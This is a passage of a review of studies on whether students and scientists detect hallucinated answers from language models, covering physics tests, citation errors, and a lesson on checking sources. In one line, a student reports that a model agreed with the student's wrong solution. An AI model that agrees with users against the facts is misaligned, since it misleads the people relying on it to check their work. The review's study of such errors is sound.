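In a follow-up survey in *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations* (2025), Dang and Nguyen told a random half of the students how few of their classmates had succeeded, then asked both halves about their attitudes to AI. According to the text, the informed students were less confident of spotting errors, but the table gives them an average confidence of 3.35 out of 4, compared with 1.69 for the others. The table's columns may be swapped. With only 43 replies, the survey would be weak evidence either way.

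### Engineering students and GPT-5.1

*Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) found a very different result among 38 students. Each student saw four multiple-choice physics problems, each with GPT-5.1's answer and a short justification, and judged whether the answer was correct.

| Problem | GPT-5.1's answer | Students who judged it correctly |
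|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | wrong | 36 of 38 |
| Mechanics 2 | right | 34 of 38 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | wrong | 34 of 38 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | right | 26 of 38 |

The students accepted only 7.9% of the wrong answers but rejected 21.1% of the right ones. The survey was about hallucinations, so they probably expected mistakes. (One passage in the paper says they were worse at rejecting wrong answers, which contradicts these figures.)

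In ordinary use, that much suspicion would lead students to reject many more right answers than wrong ones. If a model got 95 of 100 problems right, students with these error rates would accept fewer than one of the five wrong answers but reject about 20 of the right ones.

Students who used AI more often had lower total scores, with a rank correlation of −0.364 (p = 0.025). Deutsch and Oca describe this as poorer detection of hallucinations, but the total counts all four judgements, and in 16 of the 22 mistakes students rejected a right answer. Heavy users may therefore have been worse at recognising correct physics without being especially likely to believe false answers. Weaker students may also use AI more.

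The size of the correlation is uncertain too, since with 38 students the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.05 to −0.61. Students who felt more confident about detecting hallucinations also tended to score lower (correlation −0.301), but that result was not statistically significant (p = 0.066).

The engineering students caught 92% of the errors and the economics students 20%, but the engineering task was easier. The engineering students only had to make a yes-or-no judgement, which they would get right half the time by guessing. They could also solve the problem themselves and compare answer letters, whereas the economics students had to find what was wrong in a piece of prose.

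### What students say they do

Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students to describe hallucinations they had encountered, how they spotted them, and why they thought models hallucinate. The students answered in writing on a course website.

False or non-existent sources came up most often, in nearly a quarter of the 87 comments about kinds of error. Invented facts came second. One student asked for a scientist's biography and later found that some details were made up. Others described code that looked right but didn't run, or a model that kept returning to a solution that had already failed.

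These comments can't show which errors are most common, because students can report only the errors they noticed. Students can easily confirm that a source is missing or that a program crashes, but they may never notice a subtle flaw in an argument.

Of the 96 useful comments about spotting errors, 54% described judging the answer itself, for example as illogical, too general or lacking sources. The other 46% described checking the answer. Most of these checks used an outside source, such as lecture slides or a textbook, but about three in ten used the same model again, often by repeating the question to see whether the answer changed.

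Repeating a question can expose a guess, but it won't expose an error the model makes consistently. When Deutsch and Oca asked GPT-5.1 each of 20 mechanics questions 100 times, it chose the same wrong option every time on two of them. Arguing with the model is no more reliable. One student reported that it agreed with the student even when the student's solution was wrong.

Many students correctly explained that models predict likely words. Others thought a model looks up answers in a database and makes something up when it finds nothing. Students who believe this may expect a model to be reliable on any well-documented subject, but models often fail to recall facts they have stored.

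All 63 students came from one programme. They answered under their own names, which may have encouraged them to describe good habits. Shoufan and Esmaeil did not test whether the students actually checked anything.

*Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* surveyed students in Saudi Arabia, and 72% said they would not blindly trust a model's answer. The article calls this reassuring, but almost anyone would agree that blind trust is a bad idea, and the result doesn't show how many students would notice an error such as a wrong dose.

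### Scientists reading about their own papers

Scientists should be the best people to catch false statements about their own papers. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) tested this with scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center. The study used Mixtral-8x7B, a small and now old open-weight model, with a program that retrieved sentences from the papers.

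In the first phase, two scientists on the research team wrote 68 questions about their own papers and commented on the answers. The team sorted the faults into 20 types under seven headings:

- incorrect answers
- hallucinations, such as invented terms, numbers or citation details
- incomplete answers
- misread questions
- failures to combine several papers
- poor formatting
- technical failures of the system

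One question was about "BVI noise". In aeroacoustics, the study of sound from moving air, BVI stands for blade–vortex interaction, in which a rotor blade meets the swirling air left by another blade. The model expanded it as "Boundary Value Problem" and discussed monopole terms, a class of sound source, when BVI noise involves dipole terms. The explanation was internally consistent, so someone new to the field could easily have believed it. An attentive reader might have noticed that "Boundary Value Problem" doesn't abbreviate to BVI, but only someone who knew the physics would have caught the error about monopole terms.

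In the second phase, ten other scientists, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. They reacted aloud as they first read the answers, then reviewed them again with a checklist based on the error types.

| Type of error | Scientists who noted it unprompted | Scientists who noted it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
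| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misread the question | 8 | 1 |
| Wordy or repetitive | 8 | 0 |
| Invented or misdefined a term | 1 | 0 |
| False citation details | 1 | 8 |

The second column appears to count only new discoveries, since all ten scientists had already noted misinterpretations. The count of eight for citation details may be too high, because the article's text names only five scientists.

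Before they had the checklist, the scientists were good at judging the science. One, for example, objected to a definition of a diffractive optic that listed reflection, refraction and absorption but left out diffraction. But only one of the ten noticed a false citation detail, an error in the scientist's own name. In the first phase, false details had included wrong authors, journals and DOIs, and a reference to page 13 of a ten-page article.

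The scientists knew who had written their papers and where they had published them, so lack of knowledge can't explain much of why they missed the errors. They were reading for the science and probably didn't look closely at the references. Peer reviewers may miss invented references for the same reason.

The figures are numbers of scientists, not errors, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues don't report how many answers contained a false citation detail, so the result isn't a 10% detection rate. The scientists using the checklist were also reading the answers for a second time, and rereading alone would probably have turned up some new errors.

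Each scientist judged answers about their own papers, so the study can't show whether two experts would have agreed. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* describes a medical study in which evaluators agreed only moderately on the type of hallucination and how dangerous it was.

### A lesson on hallucinations

Li, Liu and colleagues, in *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, tested whether teaching helps. They studied 19 high-school students before and after a 2.5-hour lesson they gave in June 2025, in a summer course run by the University of Chicago. The lesson covered why models make things up, why they don't know about recent events, and how to check an answer.

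Before the lesson, all 19 students agreed that models can be wrong, but few could say why. Only one mentioned that a model's training data ends at a certain date, and three described how choosing likely words can produce false statements. After the lesson, 16 students could explain the first point and 18 could explain the second.

The students also did two tasks before the lesson and similar ones after it. In one, they answered questions about current events, such as whether Beyoncé had performed in Chicago on her latest tour. The models provided had no information about these events, but students could use any other tool. Before the lesson, nine students accepted at least one of a model's answers without checking it, compared with one student afterwards.

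In the other task, students had to find ten sources for a debate. Before the lesson, seven students submitted at least one source that did not exist, and after it, four did. Four students improved and one got worse, a split that could easily be due to chance. Three of the four who submitted non-existent sources after the lesson had checked their answers to the current-events questions.

Li and colleagues think effort explains much of the difference. Checking a fact about a concert takes one search, while checking ten sources means opening ten links. Several students said that a model was the more efficient way to find sources.

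Feedback is another possible explanation. The class went over the correct answers to the first set of current-events questions, so students found out that the model had misled them, but nobody told them which of their sources didn't exist. The second set also had two questions instead of four, which left fewer chances to make a mistake. The study had no comparison class, and the researchers tested the students straight after the lesson, when they were most likely to remember it.

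Knowing why models fail did not predict which students checked a model's answers. Before the lesson, the one student who knew about the training cut-off accepted an answer without checking, while 11 of the 18 who didn't mention the cut-off checked or used another source.

### Fluency, knowledge and effort

A confident answer seems to discourage checking. In the Chicago class, students checked 3 of 16 answers that a model stated plainly, and 3 of 4 that came with advice to verify them. These samples are small, and the questions differed as well as the wording. Deutsch and Oca cite a larger study of programming questions, in which people overlooked errors in nearly 40% of cases and often preferred ChatGPT's explanations for their clarity and professional tone.

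*The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined what people did when a chatbot's first answer was wrong. Each one-unit increase in trust lowered the odds that a person would still reach the right answer by about 31%, and each one-unit increase in knowledge of chatbots raised those odds by about 51%. Making the chatbot's manner warmer had no statistically significant effect.

But fluency can't be the whole explanation, because the engineering students rejected most of GPT-5.1's fluent wrong answers. They had studied the physics and could work out the answer themselves. Knowledge also helps explain the results at King's, where the stronger students did better. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite a study in which medical trainees detected hallucinations with 55% accuracy overall and only 44% in complex cases.

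The NASA scientists are the main exception, since they had the knowledge and still overlooked errors in the citation details. This is partly because checking takes effort, as few people know a DOI by heart. But scientists can easily recognise a wrong author or journal on their own paper once they look, so effort doesn't explain why they missed those errors. The checklist probably worked because it directed their attention to the right details.

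General warnings don't explain how to check an answer. The Saudi article describes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which standard warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong made no meaningful difference to medical students' diagnoses. The students already gave ChatGPT's advice little weight, which may be why the warnings had so little effect. A more specific instruction, such as to open every cited source and find the sentence that supports the claim, might work better, but none of these studies tested one over a whole term.
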